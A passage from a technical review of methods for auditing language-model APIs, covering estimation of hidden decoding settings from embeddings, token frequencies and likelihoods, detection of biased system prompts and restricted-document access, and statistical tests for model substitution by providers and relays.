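With only 100 answers per combination, some of the apparent temperature axis could also be sampling noise.

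The abstract of the Fisher study describes estimating the settings behind "a given response", but the procedure worked on 100 answers at a time. A single answer would be one point in the embedding space, and the model could have produced it at many temperatures.

### Properties that average answers reveal

Experiments in the data kernel perspective space (DKPS) use the same steps but compare average answers. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues ran three of them, each with one answer per prompt.

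The first of these experiments also concerned Fisher. Each "model" was a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with a different sentence about Fisher placed before every question. The aim was to predict how often each one would answer yes when asked whether Fisher was great. The map came from the models' answers to 100 other questions about him, and its first axis clearly separated the models with sentences about statistics from those with sentences about eugenics. The prediction for an unlabelled model was the yes rate of its nearest labelled neighbour on the map. Predictions improved with more questions and more labelled models, but extra models helped little when there were few questions.

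The 550 models included many near-duplicates. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues took 50 sentences written by Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues and made ten copies of each, adding the name of a fruit, such as "banana", to the end of each copy. With all 550 models on the map, every unlabelled model had ten near-duplicates among the references, and copying a near-duplicate's label is much easier than predicting the behaviour of a new model. Helm and colleagues accept that this probably affected the size of the errors, but they don't think it changed how the errors varied with the number of models and questions.

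The second experiment is closer to an audit. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model 50 times using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. They trained each adapter on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers. For half the adapters, the training data included nothing from the "Politics & Government" category, which stood in for sensitive data. For the other half, it included varying amounts. They then used a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their positions on the map. The classifier did about as well with 10 political prompts as with 50 prompts on topics that none of the adapters had trained on.

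The classifier learned only whether an adapter was trained on political data, but an adapter's position along the classifier's axis also tracked how much political data it was trained on. A linear fit explained 37% of the variance (R² = .37). Kendall's rank correlation τ was .42, so in about 71% of pairs, the adapter trained on more political data was further along the axis. With irrelevant prompts, τ was only .08, or about 54% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance (p = .57). The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on only the 25 adapters trained on some political data. If so, the trend isn't merely a by-product of separating them from the other 25.

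This is weak evidence that a map can recover a quantity and not only a category, though it would measure the exact share of political data poorly. A regression trained on the amounts might have done better, since the classifier was not trained on them.

The third experiment used 58 public models from the family tree of AlphaMonarch-7B, whose developers made it by combining and fine-tuning other models. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues predicted how toxic and biased each model's answers were by copying the scores of its nearest neighbour on the map. Given enough prompts, this was more accurate than using the average score of all the models or of the model's direct relatives in the tree. However, many of the models share ancestors, so a close relative was usually available as a reference.

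### Predicting scores across model families

In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) removed that advantage by leaving out the tested model's whole family. They wanted to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a few questions, using stored answers from models with known scores. The obvious alternative is to grade those few answers and use that score directly.

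The table gives the average absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the benchmarks MedQA (medical exam questions) and MATH (mathematics problems). The figures are averages over 1,024 random sets of questions.

| Questions | MedQA, map | MedQA, direct | MATH, map | MATH, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .117 | .429 | .147 | .353 |
| 4 | .097 | .177 | .105 | .167 |
| 16 | .066 | .087 | .082 | .079 |
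| 64 | .039 | .043 | .070 | .039 |

The map's advantage over direct scoring appears largest with one question, where direct scoring is a weak baseline because one answer is usually just right or wrong. Guessing the reference models' average score, without asking the new model anything, gives an error of .131 on MedQA and .234 on MATH. With one answer, the map lowers the error by only .014 on MedQA, but to .147 on MATH. By 64 questions, direct scoring is slightly worse than the map on MedQA but much better on MATH.

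The new method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, which can compare answers to different questions, shows a similar pattern on 18 tasks and 93 models. With one question per task, its error was .137, compared with .171 for DKPS and .292 for direct scoring. With eight questions, direct scoring had the lower error, .092 against .109 for the new method. On a second set of 16 tasks and 45 models, the new method still had the lower error with eight questions, .060 against .081.

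Reference models are therefore most useful when the auditor has few answers from the model under test. With enough answers, an auditor who can measure the property directly may do better without the map. An auditor can't measure a hidden temperature by scoring answers against an answer key, so measuring it directly requires something else, such as the model's token probabilities.

### Three auditing tasks

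Helm, Ohata and Priebe ran the most direct tests of the approach as an auditing tool. In each task, they trained a classifier on labelled systems on a map, then used it to predict which of two groups an unlabelled system belonged to.

The first experiment repeated the search for political training data with a newer base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 100 adapters. Half of the adapters were trained without political data, and for the other half it made up between 10% and 100% of the 500 training examples.

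The second experiment concerned covert persuasion. Helm, Ohata and Priebe wrote 100 system prompts, each describing an adviser with a particular field and audience. Half told the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches, and the other half told it to judge each option on its merits. The test questions didn't hint at the bias. They were neutral requests for advice, such as how to choose a multivitamin, and a filter excluded words like "natural" and "organic".

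In the third experiment, Helm, Ohata and Priebe tried to detect unauthorised access to documents. They built 120 customer-service chatbots for a fictional company. Each used retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Sixty chatbots could search only public documents. Of the rest, 20 could also search restricted finance documents, 20 restricted personnel documents, and 20 both.

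The table gives the error rates of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Relevant prompts | Political training data | Biased system prompt | Restricted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 25 | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| 100 | 12% | 4% | 0% |

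These rates are averages over 50 repetitions. In each one, the classifier trained on 70% of the systems and then classified the rest, using prompts that the researchers had designed to be relevant. An auditor who didn't know which prompts were relevant would do worse.

The document task was easy because a chatbot with access could quote details that the others didn't have. With one prompt, the error was close to the 17% that a perfect test for one type of document would give. A finance question can expose the 40 chatbots with access to finance documents, but it misses the 20 out of 120 with access only to personnel documents. With more prompts, the auditor is likely to ask about both types.

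The biased system prompt was harder to detect because it had little effect on any one answer, so the evidence had to come from many questions. The choice of classifier also became important. With 100 prompts, a linear support vector machine made no errors, while a classifier that copied the label of the nearest reference was wrong 15% of the time. Baum and colleagues' procedure also relies on the nearest point, though on a fitted surface, so a regression trained on the reference positions might recover temperature more accurately.

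For political training data, the error levelled off at about 12%. The hardest adapters were probably those with only 50 political examples out of 500, which may have behaved almost like the adapters with none.

These error rates come from balanced groups, and real violations may be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services have a biased system prompt and the test misclassifies 4% of both honest and biased services. It would flag about 40 honest services and 10 biased ones, so most of the flagged services would be honest. An auditor could use such a test to choose services for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not prove a violation.

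Every system ran at temperature zero, so each response distribution was a single point. The tasks are good evidence that a map can reveal differences in what systems write, but they are no evidence that it can detect a change in how much their answers vary, which is often the main effect of temperature.

### Choosing the prompts

In all of these tasks, relevant prompts gave lower error than irrelevant ones, often with a much smaller budget. But irrelevant prompts still did better than chance. Helm, Ohata and Priebe suggest that topics overlap, so a question about sport may touch on sports betting laws. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts are relevant can therefore learn something from a large and varied set.

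An auditor can also find relevant prompts without reading them. Helm, Ohata and Priebe estimated the rank with a singular value decomposition, which also gives each prompt a weight along the main direction of difference. They used these weights to split the prompts into high-weight and low-weight groups. The split matched the designers' labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on relevant and irrelevant prompts) of about .70 in all three tasks, where chance is .50.

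Even this imperfect selection helped. In the document task, ten prompts from the high-weight group brought the error close to zero, while about twenty from the low-weight group left it above 10%. In the other two tasks, the high-weight prompts did at least as well as a random selection, although prompts the researchers knew to be relevant did better.

The selection finds the prompts on which the systems differ most, without using the systems' labels. In a grid that varies only temperature, those differences would come from temperature, but if the grid also varies the system prompt, the selection might choose prompts that are sensitive to the instruction and barely affected by temperature. Helm, Johnson and Priebe instead use the labels, choosing the prompts whose map best fits the known scores of the reference models. In their tests this beat random selection. An auditor could do the same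 with known temperatures, as long as some references were kept out of the selection to check the result.

The text embedding affects which prompts look relevant. On the system-prompt task, the selection had a balanced accuracy of .71 with Nomic Embed, .58 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and .46 with the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is no better than chance. On the other two tasks, all four embeddings that Helm, Ohata and Priebe tried scored between .64 and .72. One embedding may capture a subtle difference in tone that another misses, so an auditor should check that an embedding separates the references before using it on an unknown service. Baum and colleagues report results for only one embedding.

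### Building the references

All of these results required labelled references. Each auditing task used at least 100 reference systems answering 200 prompts each, for a total of at least 20,000 answers, while a new system needed at most 200 more. The Fisher grid needed 8,100 answers to place samples of 100. Most of the answers are therefore collected before the audit begins, and the auditor can reuse them for many services or repeated checks.

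In the auditing tasks, the references also shared a base model with the system under test. The researchers could arrange this because they built every system themselves. An outside auditor can do the same for a model with published weights. For a closed model, a training-data audit requires a fine-tuning service, and a temperature grid requires an API that accepts a temperature setting. The benchmark studies show that references from other model families can help predict a score, but nobody has shown that a temperature grid from one model works for another. Different models can spread their probabilities differently at the same temperature, so such a grid could give misleading estimates. An auditor may therefore have to collect a new grid whenever the provider updates the model, even if the provider doesn't announce the update.

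## Experiments that read settings from tokens and likelihoods

An auditor who knows a model's own next-token probabilities can infer a service's decoding settings from the tokens it returns, without a reference grid, because the softmax and the truncation rules determine how each setting changes those probabilities. Two groups tried this in 2023, three years before Baum and colleagues proposed the joint Euclidean mirror.

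Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, treated the problem as an attack. Companies pay people to compare texts written under different settings, and the group estimated that comparing nine combinations could cost $63,000. A competitor could copy the best settings by paying only for queries. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, were more interested in detecting machine-written text, which is easier for someone who knows the settings. Both groups sent the same prompt repeatedly and looked at the next token.

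### Temperature from two tokens

The starting point is the base distribution, meaning the model's next-token probabilities at T = 1 before any truncation. Let p_i be the base probability of token i, and f_i its frequency in the service's answers. For any two tokens i and j,

T = ln(p_i / p_j) / ln(f_i / f_j).

The same calculation gave T = 0.5 from the ratio of "red" to "blue" in the toy vocabulary. Naseh and colleagues prove that the formula also works for temperature combined with top-k, top-p or both, because truncation preserves the ratio between any two tokens it keeps.

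They tested the formula on GPT-2, an open model from 2019, with the prompt "Students opened their". A thousand repetitions were too few for a good estimate, but 10,000 were enough. In nine tests that combined truncation with temperatures from 0.65 to 0.9, the average estimate was always slightly too high, by at most about .01. With GPT-3, temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gave estimates of .596, .701 and .795.

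The choice of tokens matters. With N answers, the standard error of the estimate is about

(T² / |z_i − z_j|) × √((1/f_i + 1/f_j) / N),

where z_i and z_j are the logits. For "red" and "blue" at T = 0.5, a thousand answers give an error of about .025. If the two logits differed by only 0.1, the error would be several times larger, because two almost equally likely tokens stay almost equally likely at any ordinary temperature. The auditor should pick tokens that are both common but clearly unequal.

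Naseh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the base probabilities of at least the two most likely tokens. The attacker could get these from an API, if it reported them, compute them from a published model, or steal an approximation of the model, although they noted that nobody had yet done the last of these for open-ended text generation. If the service added a hidden instruction, they suggested using a long prompt on the same subject, because in their tests the instruction then had little effect on the next-token probabilities. They ran every experiment on systems they had set up themselves, so the results show that the formulas work when the base distribution is right, but not whether they would work on a commercial product.

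### Counting the tokens that never appear

A token of probability p appears in none of N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N. For a token with probability .01, this is about 5% after 300 draws. In general, the auditor needs about 3/p draws before a token's absence is convincing evidence of truncation, so rare tokens require many draws. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, a token with probability .0001 would still be absent from 50,000 draws 0.7% of the time.

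Top-k is the simplest rule to recognise because the number of different tokens that appear approaches k for every prompt, whereas under top-p the number varies with the prompt. The table gives the number of queries Naseh and colleagues used to estimate k. They say this number may be somewhat higher than necessary.

| k | Top-k alone | Top-k with T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
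| 60 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer, which makes the count harder. At T = 0.8, each probability ratio is raised to the power 1.25, so a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 5,600 times less likely. The set of allowed tokens stays the same because temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability.

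Ippolito and colleagues reduced the number of queries by choosing prompts with many almost equally likely answers, such as a request for random nouns. Counting the allowed tokens is then close to the coupon collector's problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. If all k allowed tokens are equally likely, 2k ln k draws are enough to find them all with probability at least 1 − 1/k. That is about 300 draws for k = 40 and 920 for k = 100. If the rarest allowed token is up to five times rarer than in the uniform case, the bound for k = 40 rises to about 2,100.

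Their procedure compared the counts from two prompts, one asking for nouns and the other for adverbs. It stopped when the counts agreed and every token had appeared at least twice, or after 3,200 samples per prompt. In 100 simulated services with k between 1 and 500, the estimate for GPT-2 XL was exactly right 44% of the time and within 5 of the true value 80% of the time. Most larger errors occurred when k was above 300, which few services use.

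Estimating k this way doesn't require knowing the base distribution, so an auditor can try it on a closed model. But other causes can limit the number of distinct answers. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service that reuses cached replies would appear to use greedy decoding, and that one that sends each query to one of several greedy models at random would appear to use top-k sampling. With five such models, the auditor would never see more than five distinct answers to a prompt.

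### Estimating top-p

To estimate top-p, the auditor also needs the base distribution. In the toy vocabulary, top-p 0.9 at T = 1 raised the probability of "red" from .665 to .731. Dividing .665 by .731 gives .910, the total base probability of the words that top-p kept. Naseh and colleagues use this ratio to estimate p, but it is an upper limit, since any threshold between .665 and .910 keeps the same words.

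Other prompts can narrow the range. The earlier two-word prompt, with base probabilities of .731 and .269, also keeps both words, so the threshold must be above .731. That leaves a range of .731 to .910. A real vocabulary has many tokens with small probabilities, so the ranges are usually much narrower. On GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues estimated a threshold of .80 as .801 with a temperature of 0.85, and their other five estimates were within .004 of the truth. Their estimates were less accurate when the service also used top-k. For example, they estimated k = 40 and p = 0.8 as 35 and .833.

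These formulas assume that the engine applies temperature first. In the earlier example with T = 0.5 and top-p 0.85, an engine that truncated first gave "red" a probability of .881. An auditor who assumed the usual order would divide .867 by .881 and report a threshold of .984. The temperature estimate would still be correct, because it depends only on the ratio of the two words' probabilities.

Ippolito and colleagues used a method that depends less on exact probabilities. They counted the distinct tokens that appeared in the samples, then estimated the threshold by adding up that many of the largest base probabilities. They used two prompts, one for the month of a visit and one for the date of an accident in March, and drew 3,000 samples for each. They then tested the method with a base distribution from the wrong model. The table shows how often the estimate was within .05 of the true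 threshold, for 100 thresholds chosen at random between 0 and 1.

| Served model | GPT-2 as reference | GPT-3 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| BLOOM-3B | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-3 | 23% | 51% |

An auditor who always answered 0.5 would be right about 10% of the time, so GPT-3 was useless as a reference for the other four models. GPT-2 worked surprisingly well for Pythia and BLOOM, which other organisations had trained on other data, presumably because the three models give months and dates similar probabilities on these two prompts. But an auditor of a closed model cannot know in advance whether a reference will work this well.

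The group also tested the December 2022 and January 2023 versions of ChatGPT. Four prompts, with between 115 and 500 answers each, gave thresholds of .84, .74, .79 and .86, averaging .81. Since they lacked ChatGPT's base distribution, they substituted the one from whichever of five GPT-3 versions gave the most similar answers. They acknowledge that they couldn't check the result.

The estimate is weak evidence that ChatGPT used top-p at all. When Ippolito and colleagues asked it to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers in 115 rolls. All 20 would almost certainly have appeared if they had been equally likely, but language models give some numbers higher probabilities than others, and a low temperature widens the differences. Even without truncation, a number with a probability of 1% would be missing from 115 rolls about 31% of the time.

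A provider could also deliberately distort the estimates. Naseh and colleagues simulated a service that replaced a tenth of its tokens with other likely ones. The estimate was then 0.92 for a temperature of 0.8, and 0.90 for a top-p threshold of 0.8. The text became only slightly less predictable by their measure.

### The maximum-likelihood temperature

Repeating one prompt thousands of times is easy to notice, and it uses only one token of each answer. An ordinary long answer contains hundreds of draws, each from a different set of probabilities. If the auditor can run the model, they can combine all these draws using maximum likelihood, which chooses the temperature that makes the observed tokens most probable.

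Suppose the service draws token y from logits z. Its log-probability at temperature T is

ln q(y) = z_y / T − ln Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Its surprisal, s, is −ln q(y), which is large when the token is unlikely. The entropy, H, is the average surprisal over all the tokens that the model could have drawn at that step. Differentiating the log-probability with respect to T gives

d ln q(y) / dT = (E[z] − z_y) / T² = (s − H) / T,

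where E[z] is the average logit at temperature T. This derivative is called the score. The second equality holds because the logarithm of the sum appears in both s and H and cancels out.

The estimate is the temperature T at which the scores add up to zero, so the total surprisal of the text equals its total entropy. The auditor raises T if the tokens are more surprising than the model's probabilities predict and lowers it if they are less surprising. Equivalently, the observed logits must have the same total as the expected ones. The expected total falls as T rises (unless all the logits are equal at every step), so there is at most one solution, and a simple numerical search can find it.

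In the toy vocabulary, suppose an auditor collects 87 answers of "red", 12 of "blue" and 1 of "green". The average observed logit is (87 × 2 + 12 × 1) / 100 = 1.86. At T = 0.5 the expected average is 1.851, which is slightly too low. It reaches 1.86 at T = 0.49, the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The standard error comes from the variance of the score. Let V be the variance of surprisal at a typical step. Each token's score then has a variance of V/T², and the scores of N tokens have a total variance of NV/T². In large samples, the standard error is one over the square root of that total:

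standard error ≈ T / √(NV).

Dependence between the tokens in a text doesn't invalidate the sum. The next token's surprisal equals the entropy on average, whatever text came before, so the errors at different steps are uncorrelated. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fits a temperature as part of a test for model substitution and uses the same property to calculate the variance of its scores.

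With T = 0.7, V = 0.5 and N = 10,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.7/√5,000, or about .01. This V is only an illustration, since V depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. In the toy vocabulary, V is .42 at T = 1 and .63 at T = 0.5. Steps where only one token is plausible have a V near zero, so even many of them add almost nothing to the estimate.

Using every token is also more precise than comparing two. With 1,000 toy answers at T = 1, the standard error is .049 using every token and .075 using the ratio of "red" to "blue".

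The formula can fail to give an estimate at very low temperatures. At T = 0.1, a thousand toy answers would have about a 96% chance of all being "red". The likelihood would then keep rising as T approached zero, so the auditor could conclude only that the temperature was low.

Truncation and penalties bias the temperature estimate if the auditor ignores them. Under top-p 0.9 at T = 1, the toy service never answers "green", and the maximum-likelihood temperature is 0.69. With a repetition penalty of 1.1 after "red" has appeared, the estimate is 1.13. A service that uses both could seem to have a normal temperature. The auditor can avoid this by including each candidate rule in the probabilities and estimating all the settings together.

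Ordinary text can also give evidence of truncation without thousands of repetitions. Suppose a top-p rule would remove an average of 3% of the probability at each step. Without truncation, the chance that 200 consecutive tokens all fall outside the removed part is about 0.2%. A single token from the removed part rules out that threshold, provided the auditor has the right probabilities and order of operations.

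### Estimating the temperature of any text

Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy tested the maximum-likelihood estimate in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite and DeepSeek families. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and were all quantized to 4 bits. Each model wrote ten 200-token texts at each of 25 temperatures between 0.001 and 2.401, starting from a single random token and without truncation. He then estimated the temperature of every text, first with the model that had written it and then with others.

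When the same model was used to generate the text and estimate its temperature, the estimates for most models were close to the true temperature in the middle of the range but inaccurate at both ends. At low temperatures, different settings produced identical texts, so no method could have told them apart. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at high temperatures. One possible cause is that an auditor who has only text must reconstruct the tokens. A model might write "unlikely" as "un" and "likely", while its tokenizer turns the finished word into one token with a different probability. Such mismatches are probably more common in the disordered text that high temperatures produce.

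Short texts also limit precision. With V = 0.5, the standard error for 200 tokens at T = 0.7 is .07, and averaging ten texts reduces it to about .02. The experiment could therefore reveal large biases but not an error of .01.

The results were much less consistent when a different model scored the text. Qwen3-8B estimated the temperature of Qwen3-4B's texts almost as well as Qwen3-4B itself, and models in the Llama and Granite families also worked on text from others in the same family. The DeepSeek models tended to overestimate the temperature. When one of them scored text from Llama 3.1 8B, its estimates followed an S-shaped curve. When Gemma 3 1B scored text from Qwen3-14B, its estimates had little or no relation to the true temperature. The base version of Qwen3-14B, which was not trained to follow instructions, was the best scorer overall.

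Mikhaylovskiy attributes the overestimates to fine-tuning, which makes a model's probabilities more concentrated. The mathematics supports this, because if the scoring model's logits are c times those of the model that wrote the text, text sampled at temperature T gets an estimate of cT. With c = 1.5, text sampled at 0.6 is estimated at 0.9, and the fit is perfect because the scoring model's probabilities at 0.9 equal the writing model's at 0.6.

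The method also gives a temperature for text that was not sampled from a model. Using Qwen3-14B Base, Mikhaylovskiy scored 300 texts from each of nine collections, most of them written by people. The average temperatures ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. Values near 1 make sense because human writing should look typical of samples drawn at T = 1 from a model trained to predict it. But an auditor can't treat a plausible temperature as evidence that the scoring model is the right one.

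### Likelihoods and embeddings compared

An auditor who has the right model needs far less data when using likelihood. Suppose that a two-sentence answer about R.A. Fisher has 50 tokens and that V is again 0.5. At T = 0.7, the standard error would be .014 with 100 answers, the number Baum and colleagues used for each setting. It would be about .05 with eight answers and .14 with one. Baum and colleagues' estimates from 100 answers still had noticeable bias and variance.

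Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a text embedding is computed from the text and can't contain more information about the temperature than the text does. With the right probabilities, the maximum-likelihood estimate is as precise in large samples as any unbiased method can be. If a higher temperature leads a model to choose an unusual synonym, the surprisal of that word may rise sharply while the embedding barely changes.

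Even a summary of the model's own probabilities can fail to distinguish two temperatures. In *Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. The study measured how temperature changed the next-token probabilities. Averages and percentiles of those measurements clearly separated 1.5 from the other two temperatures, but not 0.3 from 0.8. The likelihood of the chosen tokens should separate 0.3 from 0.8 easily, since each answer had nearly 300 tokens.

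The likelihood method needs the model's probabilities but no labelled answers. *API-TAIL* scored 200 answers with models of about 30 billion parameters in two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The embedding method works without probabilities if it has a labelled grid, so it may be the only option for a closed model that still accepts a temperature setting.

An API that reports log-probabilities offers a compromise, because these values come from the served model and already reflect any hidden instruction. However, the API reports them for only a short list of tokens. When Parupudi and colleagues recorded the 100 most likely tokens at each step, only 0.09% of the tokens drawn at T = 0.8 were missing from the list. At T = 1.5, 88% were missing even from the top 200. An auditor could probably estimate an ordinary temperature from such a list, but not a very high one.

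Both methods can fail when the reference is wrong. In the earlier toy example of a hidden instruction, the true temperature was 1, but the embedding curve gave 0.53 and maximum likelihood gives 0.58. In principle, the auditor could detect the problem from several hundred answers, because the service returns "green" more often and "blue" less often than any single temperature allows. An embedding that separated the three words would reveal the same mismatch.

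Real answers show a similar effect. For short answers that should have been sampled at a temperature of 0.5, API-TAIL's maximum-likelihood estimate of the temperature averaged 0.498 when the service was honest and 0.561 when a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model. An auditor who looked only at the temperature would wrongly blame the temperature setting for the change.

With the embedding method, the auditor can collect the reference grid through the service itself, so the references include the same hidden instruction, engine and truncation order as the answers under test. A likelihood calculated on the auditor's own computer includes none of these unless the auditor adds them. This advantage helps only if the service lets the auditor choose the temperature for the references but hides the temperature used for the answers under test, for example because those answers come from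 a separate chat product with the same instruction.

No published study appears to have used both methods to estimate temperature from the same answers. The closest comparison is the case study in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. On two models and two sets of prompts, a test that scored tokens with a reference model detected changes in temperature and top-p more reliably than one that compared the answers character by character. However, character comparison is much cruder than a text embedding, and neither test estimated the size of the change.

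Baum and colleagues' answers would make a good first comparison. Anyone with the answers and the weights of the model that generated them could calculate a maximum-likelihood temperature for each of the 81 combinations and compare its error with the mirror's. Repeating the calculation with a related model, and without the instruction about eugenics, would show how quickly the likelihood method loses its advantage.

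## Tests for model substitution when the settings are unknown

An auditor who assumes the wrong model can misestimate the temperature. When the auditor is checking the model instead, unfamiliar settings can make an honest service look as if it were running a different model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test sends five prompts, 50 times each, that ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options such as numbers or colours. It then compares how often each option was chosen with the frequencies in 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. The test detects real substitutions easily. In each of 240 pairings of 16 models, the average p-value (the probability that an honest service would differ from the reference by at least as much) was below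 .005.

They then kept the model and changed only its configuration, in up to 26 ways, and ran 100 audits for each change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each small change, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. But DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% when a system prompt made a harmless request, such as for lowercase answers. GPT-6 Sol passed none under larger changes, such as a neutral persona or a long irrelevant context. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone can't determine whether a difference comes from another model or from something else in the service.

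After an alarm, their method can also identify the most likely substitute by finding the candidate model whose stored answers fit best. This could make the error worse, because the candidates don't include the advertised model with an extra system prompt. If an honest relay added such a prompt, the method would attribute its effect to whichever other model looked most similar.

### One model, many honest services

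Most substitution tests start from a simple null hypothesis. It states that the service's response distribution P equals that of the advertised model M under one reference configuration c₀:

P = P(M, c₀).

A composite null requires only that some legitimate configuration fits:

P = P(M, c) for some c in C.

Here C is the set of configurations an honest provider might use, including temperatures, truncation rules, penalties and default system prompts. A single configuration c in C has to explain the answers to every prompt.

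What belongs in C depends on what the customer wants to know, which is not a statistical question. If a customer requests temperature 1 and the provider uses 0.5, the provider has broken a promise without substituting the model. The audit should flag this if the customer wants to detect changed settings, but not if the customer only wants to detect substitution.

A larger C usually reduces power. In the earlier toy audit, the provider promised T = 1, and the auditor raised the alarm if at least 76 of 100 answers were "red". Suppose any temperature from 0.5 to 1 is now legitimate. An honest service at T = 0.5 answers "red" 87% of the time, so the auditor has to raise the threshold to 93 to keep false alarms below 5%. A substitute that answers "red" 90% of the time almost always reaches the old threshold, but it reaches the new one in only 21% of audits.

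The auditor can regain some power by looking for patterns that no legitimate setting produces. No temperature makes "green" more common than "blue", for example, so enough answers would expose a substitute that reversed their order. But once C includes T = 0.5, the earlier substitute with doubled logits satisfies the null hypothesis, so no test can detect it.

More data doesn't solve the problem for a test with a simple null, because it makes harmless differences easier to detect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct whether R.A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that most people would consider equivalent. They collected 168,700 answers to each wording. The model said yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other, a gap far too large to be explained by sampling error.

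Their solution is to sample several acceptable wordings and measure the distance to the nearest one:

min d(F′, F), over all F in F₀.

The test estimates the distance d between F′, the response distribution under test, and F₀, the set of acceptable distributions. An auditor could build F₀ from different decoding settings instead of different wordings. The estimated distance is never exactly zero, so the auditor has to choose a threshold. Adding acceptable distributions without collecting more answers for each lowers the test's power, because one badly estimated distribution may land close to F′ by chance. For yes-or-no answers only, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm prove that their test controls false alarms and detects real differences as the sample grows.

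### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question of which model an API serves as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is a squared maximum mean discrepancy:

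(average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

For one-word answers, the test statistic is the squared distance between two lists of word probabilities. To learn how large it would be by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the reference model, or shuffles the API and reference answers together, and recalculates the statistic each time.

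This similarity measure compares only the token frequencies at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens combine. Even so, it needed fewer samples than measures that can in theory detect any difference. One of those counts only exact repeats, and long answers hardly ever repeat. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (Watermarking slightly changes the token probabilities so that software can later recognise the text.)

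The table shows the power for three models, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Change to the service | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | .79 | .08 | .30 |
| 4-bit quantization | .93 | 1.00 | .89 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | .62 | .72 |
| Temperature 0.5 instead of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.5 instead of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .97 |

The test detects these temperature changes more reliably than it detects 8-bit quantization. It assumes that both samples use the same settings. If they don't, an honest service that uses an undisclosed temperature will look more suspicious than a dishonest one that quantizes the model.

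In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each a single model from a single provider), covering four Llama models and nine providers. The researchers requested temperature 1 and counted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as acceptable, so the null hypothesis was composite, with two members. The test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from those of both versions. This rule keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, because a service that really runs the 16-bit weights will rarely differ significantly from the 16-bit reference.

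The composite rule also lowers power. Power against a watermarked Llama-3 8B was .62 with a single reference and .30 under the composite rule, although the composite test also used a stricter significance level of 1% instead of 5%.

The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each test on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. A flag doesn't identify the cause, however. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference model's, as they would be at a lower temperature. On one set of prompts, the outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Temperature probably wasn't the whole explanation, because Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved only 6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision model.

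To generate the reference answers, Gao and colleagues had to infer which chat template the providers used to format users' messages. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but the token counts that the providers reported didn't match this template, so the researchers used the older Llama 3 template instead. With the default template, the reference model would have received text that the providers' models hadn't, and the test might have flagged honest services.

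### Methods that fail on close substitutes

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods against providers that quantize the model, replace it for only some requests or restrict the information they return. Most of the methods failed in at least one of these cases. The paper also uses a simple null hypothesis.

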